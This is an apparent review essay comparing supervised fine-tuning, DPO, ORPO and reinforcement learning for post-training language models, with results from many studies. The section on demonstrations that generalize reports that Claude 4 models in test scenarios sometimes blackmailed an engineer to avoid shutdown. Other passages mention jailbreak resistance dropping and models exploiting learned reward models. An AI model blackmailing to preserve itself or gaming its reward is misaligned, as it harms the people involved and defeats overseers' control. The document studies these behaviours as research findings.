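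Weak pairs can also pass on their own faults. Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7% after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B, which supplied the preferred answers, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. This can't be the only cause, because resistance also fell, to 82.0%, with pairs from Llama models, where the larger model is safer. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1%, and the researchers suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets contribute to the drop.

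### Why judging can be easier than writing

Although ILR's judge and demonstrator came from the same small model, the judge's choices improved the demonstrations. Recognising a better answer can be easier than writing one, which is the usual argument for collecting comparisons on difficult tasks.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the same holds for what a model has to learn. They ask why RLHF should work better than DPO, since the reward model's scores add no human judgements to the comparisons it learned from. They prove that the two approaches have the same solution when optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

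In practice, online DPO outperformed ordinary DPO when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both, so that only the data changed. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a training pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that GPT-4o preferred Pythia 1.4B's summaries to human-written ones 26.2% of the time after SFT, 49.7% after DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 52.2%, while a round of online DPO after ordinary DPO reached 59.3%.

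Their explanation is that a reward model has something simpler to learn. It scores a finished answer, whereas a policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in mind. In the theory, the value of writing token $a$ after text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

where the sum covers every complete answer $y$ that begins this way. Finding a way through a maze involves a similar difference. To check a route, one needs to see only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find a route one needs to know which way to turn at each junction.

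Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, and a good reward may be simpler than a good policy. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward, which takes computation but no further judgements. In support of the idea that the reward is simpler, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

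They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways. First, they shortened the summaries to two words, so that generating one took almost no planning. Online DPO raised the win rate by only 1.3 points, from 21.9% for ordinary DPO to 23.2%. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human reference in the same order. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to encode the reference, and generating the best summary would then only require copying it out. Online DPO gave no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for ordinary DPO, although a second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358.

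The ROUGE-L result also has a simpler interpretation. A reward model without access to the reference will estimate ROUGE-L poorly, so the test may show only that an inaccurate reward model doesn't help. The evidence also comes from a single kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one that held up best in their tests.

The argument covers how much a model can learn from a given set of comparisons, but not how to correct errors in them. Ye and colleagues ran DPO with new answers and a separate judge, as in online DPO, and it still failed when the judge was weak. When the judge is weak, improving it is likely to matter more than the choice between DPO and RLHF.

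### Demonstrations that carry over to new situations

Comparisons can also fail because they don't cover the situations in which a fault appears. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this behaviour came mainly from pre-training and that later training had failed to discourage it. Most of the later alignment training was RLHF on ordinary conversations, without the tools that Claude had in the tests. Anthropic's shorter companion article, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of this training reduced such actions only slightly in a smaller model, and that the improvement soon stopped.

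Kutasov and colleagues looked for better demonstrations, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. Before additional training, the model took harmful actions an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario.

| Additional SFT examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude behaves well in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
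| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in scenarios nearly identical to the tests was surprisingly ineffective, and adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The examples least like the tests were those in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They matched the result of a dataset 28 times as large that paired test-like scenarios with explanations. They also gave the best overall score on an automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour, where training on test-like scenarios carried over poorly.

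The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

Training on documents in the style of pre-training data also generalized. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This lowered the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not concern blackmail.

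The preference model did not make up for the poor demonstrations. When Kutasov and colleagues used its scores to select examples of good behaviour in the test-like scenarios, the results were worse than when they simply checked that Claude had not misbehaved. They think neither the preference model nor Claude itself had learned well what good behaviour looked like in this setting.

To test whether the gains would last, Anthropic trained four versions of a smaller model on different documents and demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic reported that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. The later training therefore did not make up for weaker preparation. Because that training also targeted good behaviour, the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on something else, such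 as coding. A later Anthropic study, in which AI agents developed the alignment training, left the same question open.

### Faults that comparisons have repaired

Comparisons have repaired errors copied from weak demonstrators when the judge could reliably tell right from wrong, as Ye and colleagues' oracle could. They have also improved general skills in models first trained on good demonstrations, even when both answers in each pair were weak, and they made OLMo 3 invent biographies less often. With a judge as weak as the demonstrator, comparisons helped consistently only when Ye and colleagues used them to correct the demonstrations. None of these experiments shows that comparisons can remove an error the judge shares, or change behaviour in situations unlike those the judges saw.

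## Preference training without a separate demonstration stage

If faults in the demonstrations are hard to remove later, developers could skip them and train on comparisons alone. Researchers did this before SFT became the usual first stage, and several have tried it since. It has worked best when the starting model could already do something close to the task, or when training sampled the model's own answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from training on preferences rather than checkable rewards.

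### Early systems and their substitutes for SFT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied reinforcement learning from human preferences to GPT-2, a pre-trained text predictor, without any written demonstrations of how an assistant should answer. The tasks hardly needed them. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage in a more positive tone or with more physical description. GPT-2 could already continue passages, so the preferences had to change only the style, which took very little data.

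The initial model replaced the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference policy. One trial used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of human judges. Letting a small GPT-2 move further from the initial model increased its reward but made its text less natural.

Summarising needed more data and worked less well. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI reported that the 774-million-parameter model learned to copy whole sentences from the text, even with 60,000 human labels. The labellers had preferred copied sentences because OpenAI had asked them only to make sure that the summaries were accurate. The fault came from the labellers' judgements, so leaving out demonstrations could not have prevented it.

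Anthropic's first RLHF assistants needed to behave like assistants from the start. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) achieved this with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. They wrote a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless replies and placed it before a large number of texts. Half of the texts came from the pre-training data, and the rest were questions and top-rated answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, formatted as conversations.

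A pre-trained 52-billion-parameter model $\pi_0$ then read each text $s$ after the prompt, and the researchers recorded its 50 most probable next tokens at every position. Finally, they trained models of various sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,\, s_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\big)$$

This is still imitation, but the target is the prompted model's distribution over possible next tokens rather than the word a Stack Exchange user wrote. When the 52-billion-parameter model learned from itself, the targets could not contain facts that were new to it. The smaller models, however, imitated a stronger one, with the risks that brings.

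Anthropic soon dropped context distillation and, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), started RLHF directly from pre-trained models. Its researchers wrote that context distillation had brought little benefit because reinforcement learning improved the models far more. They gave no measurements for this comparison, and they had plenty of feedback, including 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The models they trained on AI feedback in the same work still began with a supervised stage.

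A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) replaced that supervised stage with preference training. Its 175-billion-parameter models all started from the same model, which had received 250 steps of RLHF for helpfulness. This was meant to make the comparison between them cleaner and keep each one reasonably helpful.

### The Zephyr ablation

All these systems used reinforcement learning. The best-known attempt to use DPO without SFT gave much worse results. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built a chat model from Mistral 7B by running SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then DPO on UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each prompt. They also trained versions that left out parts of this process to find out what each stage contributed.

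| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. In this version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

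Tunstall and colleagues concluded that models can't learn from feedback at all without SFT. Their sample conversation supports a narrower conclusion, that the model trained only with DPO had not learned to end its response. When asked where a runner stands after overtaking the person in second place, it gave the right answer, in the same words as the model trained with both SFT and DPO, but then kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn.

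The ablation has no score for the untrained Mistral model, so it can't show how much the model learned from DPO alone. The DPO runs also used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the SFT rate. A rate that low is better suited to refining an existing assistant than to creating one.

One epoch of DPO after SFT brought only a modest gain, which on AlpacaEval was 0.4 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.2. The final Zephyr model, trained with three epochs of DPO, reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval, whereas further SFT on the top-rated answers lowered both scores. The benefit of UltraFeedback therefore seems to have come from contrasting good answers with worse ones rather than from imitating the good ones.

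The amount of SFT also affected how long DPO could usefully run. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, a clear sign of overfitting. More DPO still improved the model's conversation if SFT had lasted one epoch, but made the model worse if SFT had lasted longer. This agrees with the evidence from reinforcement learning that too much SFT prepares a model poorly for later training, although Li, Yu and Wang found in experiments on security flaws that DPO benefited from longer SFT.

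### Why DPO from a base model can fail

Because the DPO loss depends only on relative probabilities, it can fall to zero without making the preferred answer likely. In an example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a policy with a DPO loss of zero assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, zero to the rejected one and 0.8 to something else.

This is a particular problem for a base model, because most of its probability is on text that isn't an assistant's answer. Suppose a base model responds to a question with a good answer 2% of the time, a bad answer 2% of the time and something else, such as more questions, 96% of the time. DPO could make good answers 19 times as common as bad ones by changing their shares to 3.8% and 0.2%, but the model would still write something else 96% of the time. If SFT had first reduced the other text to 4% and divided the rest equally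 between good and bad answers, the same change in the ratio would make 91% of the model's responses good answers.

The DPO gradient also suggests why Zephyr's DPO-only version failed to stop. For each pair, the gradient is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Both answers in a preference pair are written in an assistant's voice and end with an end-of-turn marker. The preferred answer's gradient strengthens these shared features and the rejected answer's gradient weakens them, so the two largely cancel, leaving the differences between the answers. SFT has no such cancellation because it only raises the probability of the text it trains on.

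*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) relies on this division of labour. Its method keeps people's choices private but treats the answers themselves as public. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers would reveal which ones people chose, so the method runs one epoch of SFT on the preferred and rejected answers equally and uses the resulting model as the reference policy for DPO. According to the paper, SFT is needed here only to teach the subject matter and the expected format. This kind of SFT adds the log-probability gradients of the two answers, whereas DPO subtracts one from the other, so SFT strengthens the shared habits that DPO leaves alone. It also makes the rejected answers more probable, as SFT on preferred answers did in Hong and colleagues' pilot.

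During reinforcement learning, the model samples the other 96% of the base model's text, so training can make that text less likely if the reward model gives it low scores.

### Reinforcement learning on preferences from a base model

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compare preference-based reinforcement learning with and without SFT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers. Some runs started from the base model, with a fixed text before each prompt that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. Others started from the same base model after SFT on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 6,000 other prompts.

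The table gives the average score on three chat tests, one of which uses a scale from −100 to 100.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.4 | −19.8 |
| SFT only | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| The developer's own assistant | 10.1 | 23.1 |

Preference training can turn a base model into an assistant. Both models, trained without demonstrations, scored about as well as the versions Meta and Alibaba had released after much longer post-training. The introductory text partly replaced SFT, as Anthropic's prompt had done in context distillation.

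Still, SFT on a small set of demonstrations raised Llama's final score by 22 points and Qwen's by 7.5. Part of the gain may be due to the teacher, Gemini, which was a much stronger model than either student and whose style may have scored well with the automatic judges. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already received more training aimed at such tests, which might explain why it gained less from the demonstrations.

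The pattern was similar in a second set of runs, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Llama scored 15.6 without SFT and 35.4 with it, while Qwen scored 29.0 without it and 34.7 with it. SFT made an even larger difference to Llama's creative writing. In the runs without written reasoning, Llama scored 47.5 on that test when training started from the base model and 84.2 when it started from the SFT model.

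One exception was PopQA, a test of obscure facts, on which Llama scored 29.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 24.5% after both stages. This is consistent with the idea that a stronger model's demonstrations encourage a weaker model to guess. But the evidence is weak, because the gap was only about one point for Qwen, and for Llama when it wrote out its reasoning.

### ORPO and other single-stage losses

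Instead of removing imitation, a developer can combine it with preference learning. Hong and colleagues did this with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which trains a base model directly on comparisons with a single loss and no reference policy. ORPO measures an answer's probability per token, as a geometric mean, and converts it to odds:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

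The loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. It trains the model to write in the format of an assistant and to end its answers. The odds-ratio term falls as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Hong and colleagues set the weight of this term, λ, to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

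With weights this small, imitation provides most of the training signal. Suppose the average token probability is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, which gives odds of 1 and 0.67. At λ = 0.25, the gradient pushes the preferred answer's $\log p_\theta$ up with a strength of 1.2, of which 1.0 comes from the SFT term, and pushes the rejected answer's down with a strength of only 0.17. ORPO therefore still performs SFT, though not as a separate stage. The preferred answers serve as demonstrations, so if they state facts that the model doesn't know, the model can still learn to guess.

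The odds affect the size of each step through a factor of $1/(1-p_\theta)$, which grows with the answer's probability, from about 1.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 10 at 0.9. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' statement that the factor strengthens the gradient when the probability is low. When a base model is still unlikely to write the preferred answer, most of the increase in that answer's probability comes from the SFT term.

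*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) lists RRHF, a 2023 method, among the alternatives to DPO. RRHF's loss combines a term for imitating the preferred answer with a contrast term that penalises the model only while the rejected answer has the higher average log-probability. SimPO has no imitation term, so it still depends on an earlier SFT stage to teach the format.

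In Hong and colleagues' most striking result, Phi-2 trained on UltraFeedback won 71.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with ORPO, 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO, and 48.4% with SFT alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4, the win rates were 6.4%, 0.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

The two-stage baseline was weak, however. DPO added only about two points to SFT on the original AlpacaEval. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with the same baseline recipe, both the SFT and the SFT-plus-DPO models produced outputs that "could not be evaluated". They take this as a sign that ORPO learns faster from limited data, which may be true, but the baselines had only one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. A developer using two stages would normally have a separate, larger set of demonstrations.

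Zephyr is a fairer opponent, because its developers tuned the two-stage recipe for the same base model, Mistral 7B.

| Mistral 7B trained with | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback (Zephyr) | 90.6% | 11.0% | 7.34 |
| ORPO on UltraFeedback | 87.9% | 11.3% | 7.24 |
| ORPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback | 91.4% | 12.2% | 7.32 |

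These differences are small, as the standard errors on both versions of AlpacaEval are about one point. ORPO's main advantage over a good two-stage recipe is that it reached about the same quality without training on 200,000 UltraChat conversations, running a second stage or keeping a reference model in memory.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments show that DPO can work without SFT on some tasks. Feng and Yang (2026) tested the simplest case, a task with only two possible answers, in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was preferred and the wrong label rejected, so this evidence concerns a checkable task. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with both. Each figure comes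 from a single run, and Feng and Yang don't treat the differences as significant.

DPO needs no preparation here because it has almost the same loss as SFT. Two labels have probabilities that add up to one, so raising one relative to the other also raises it in absolute terms. Feng and Yang's version of the loss has no reference policy, and for two labels it simplifies at β = 1 to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

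which is exactly the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the steps but still rewards certainty about the correct label. An assistant's answers have no such limit, since there is always other text to which the probability can go.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences in one domain, then tested their open-ended answers in that domain and a new one. Some models went straight to preference training, while others first had SFT on data from the training domain. Besides DPO, the researchers used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from answers individually labelled as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

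The summary and advice scores below are the percentage of cases in which GPT-5 nano preferred the model's answer to a human's. The safety scores are the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag.

| Model and method | Test | Without SFT | With SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DPO | Summaries of Reddit posts (training domain) | 85.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | Summaries of news articles (new domain) | 38.3% | 58.1% |
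| Llama 3.1, KTO | Summaries of Reddit posts (training domain) | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1, KTO | Summaries of news articles (new domain) | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | Advice on engineering (training domain) | 64.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | Advice on cooking (new domain) | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1, KTO | Safety on prompts about violence (new domain) | 70.5% | 35.5% |
| OLMo 3, KTO | Safety on prompts about violence (new domain) | 76.5% | 61.6% |

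DPO without SFT raised the base Llama model's score on Reddit posts from 45.0% to 85.2%, well above the 59.6% that SFT alone achieved. The task probably helped, because Reddit users often add their own short summaries to long posts and a base model will have seen the format many times. The researchers also cut answers off at 128 tokens in the test of advice, so a model that never learned to stop, like Zephyr's DPO-only version, would have lost less there than on MT-Bench.

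SFT mattered more when the domain changed. On news articles, it added 20 points to Llama's DPO score and 10 to its KTO score, even though the demonstrations came from Reddit. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because the two-stage models trained on the Reddit data twice. SFT made little difference on advice.

On safety, the models trained with KTO did much better without SFT. The demonstrations are a likely cause, because the safety dataset records which of two answers is safer, and the safer answer can still be harmful. SFT on it may therefore teach a model to comply with harmful requests. After SFT alone, both models scored only 39% to 42% on prompts about violence. When Karouzos and colleagues instead used demonstrations from a larger model that they had told to decline harmful requests, OLMo 3 scored 95.6% after SFT alone. DPO on pairs with the larger model's reply as the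 preferred answer then lowered the score to 63.1%.

The moderation service checks only for harmful content, so an irrelevant answer counts as safe. Part of the advantage of skipping SFT could therefore come from answers that don't address the request. The choice of method also mattered. OLMo 3 scored 58.1% with DPO and no SFT, compared with 76.5% with KTO.

Feng and Pilanci were less positive about DPO without SFT. They compared starting points with and without SFT while testing their own method, which trains a small preference classifier on top of a frozen language model. They report that DPO alone often fails to beat a large model trained with SFT, and that it needs an SFT start to be effective. They found ORPO the least sensitive to the starting point, which is consistent with its built-in SFT term.

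The scores that Feng and Pilanci present come from models that started with SFT, so they don't measure how much leaving it out hurts performance. The ranking of the methods also differs between benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 7.4% after SFT, 12.9% after ORPO and 18.9% after DPO. On MT-Bench, the respective scores were 5.0, 6.0 and 3.9, putting DPO last instead of first. With only 20 questions per judge, chance could account for some of this disagreement.

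Feng and Pilanci's conclusion about DPO conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' summarization results for the same Llama model, where DPO without SFT beat SFT alone by 26 points on Reddit posts and by two on news articles. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A summary has a familiar form and an obvious subject, whereas a general assistant also has to learn whose turn it is to speak. In one of Feng and Pilanci's examples, Llama trained with DPO but without SFT used an assistant's enthusiastic tone but confused the user's role with its own. Given the opening "After watching the film, I felt", it replied, "It's wonderful that I felt moved by the film!"

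## Reinforcement learning started from the base model

Developers can also skip SFT when a program can check the answers. In direct RL, which many papers call "zero RL", reinforcement learning starts from the base model and rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics or code. This method has produced strong reasoning models and, in one controlled test, avoided some side effects of SFT. But its success depends heavily on the base model's pre-training data, and rewarding correct answers does not make the reasoning readable or give the assistant a chosen character. Almost all the evidence comes from training on checkable answers rather than on preferences.

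### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Before each problem, DeepSeek placed a short text announcing a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers. The model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Each score was the sum of two rewards with equal weight:

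$$r = r_{\mathrm{accuracy}} + r_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The accuracy reward came from the usual automatic check. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Such solutions often leave out reflection and checking. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had found that models exploit them in large-scale training.

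Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

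However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that this happened because the base model's training text is mostly in those two languages. Correct answers received the same reward whether they used one language or two, so training did nothing to discourage the mixing. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

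### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

DeepSeek began its next model, DeepSeek-R1, with SFT on thousands of demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a second round of SFT that added general tasks such as writing, and a final round of reinforcement learning. To discourage language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance.

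| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
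| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The demonstrations helped most with abilities that R1-Zero's reward had not measured. After the first SFT stage, the new model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and won twice as many AlpacaEval comparisons. It was worse at mathematics, but reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of demonstrations.

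On the Chinese olympiad, even the finished R1 scored nine points below R1-Zero. The demonstrations may have done lasting harm, but the gap could also come from R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which used the language reward and a lower maximum answer length.

### A controlled test at successive stages of pre-training

R1 and R1-Zero differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran direct RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL on the same school mathematics problems. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while direct RL used only the final answers.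 Every run continued until it stopped improving.

Direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% when it started from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens. That is a fifth of the amount usually considered efficient for a model of this size. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint, direct RL beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL. Even a small model with very little pretraining could therefore improve from its own attempts, without worked solutions during RL.

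The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training failed on some random seeds. In one failed run, the model earned only the small credit for correct formatting on held-out problems, but a developer could not have seen this from the reward on training problems, which rose just as it did in a successful run.

Direct RL was also weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved the model but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pre-training. Sampling more answers per problem may not help when correct answers are rare. In a separate test on school problems, 64 answers per problem led to about the same final accuracy as 5, even on a set chosen to be hard for the model.

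The comparison also depended on how varied the demonstrations were. The dataset contains about 23 solutions to each problem, and a model fine-tuned on all of them solved more problems within 8 or 32 attempts than a model trained with direct RL. Adding RL after this fine-tuning gave the best pass@1. Part of SFT's weakness in the main comparison therefore came from showing the model only one solution to each problem. Few developers could pay people to write 23 solutions per problem, although a stronger model could generate them.

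SFT lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct RL left it almost unchanged. Direct RL's advantage is real, but the experiment may exaggerate it. The SFT data contained only mathematics, whereas developers of assistants normally use a broad mixture. Bansal and colleagues also used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for direct RL, and only direct RL had a KL penalty to limit drift.

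They then tried using both kinds of training at once. At each step, they calculated one update from reinforcement learning and another from SFT, starting from the same weights, and applied the average:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{RL}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the model's general abilities. Its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT alone, so the model could sometimes solve a wider range of problems but was less reliable on a single attempt.

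### Sharpening or widening

Researchers disagree about whether RL applied directly to a base model gives it new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view, often called sharpening, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained this way on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

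In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve almost every AIME problem that their trained versions could solve.

To check whether the base model had simply guessed the right number in hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that base models assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, though they measured this on only two problems.

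By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Demonstrations from a stronger model can therefore teach a student solutions it would hardly ever find by itself.

Bansal and colleagues argue that SFT causes the sharpening. In their experiments, RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL from the base model raised both. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during SFT, so it had less to discover during RL. This would fit Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues' finding that repeated SFT lowered Qwen3 4B's final scores.

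SFT can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no separate SFT stage either. Their base models had received far more pre-training than Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, so they may have had less left to discover.

Sharpening can also look like a new ability when the model gets too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and training raises this to 20%. Pass@32 rises from about 27% to 99.9%, even though the untrained model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 1,024 attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, so some of the widening they report could be sharpening of very rare solutions.

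Other researchers reply that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do if it lasts long enough. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the argument that, to find new solutions, a model needs unfamiliar tasks and enough time. But longer training can also destroy variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found both effects. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, so the average hid the gain.

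Chance alone could produce some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and then, without any training, a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. But the researchers also found that restricting updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

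Small benchmarks also make drops in pass@k uncertain. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability, partly because a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the benchmark had 30 problems, like AIME, that drop would amount to one problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) proposes a statistical test for such cases and argues that a real drop shows how training redistributed the model's successes among problems, not that its ability has a fixed ceiling.

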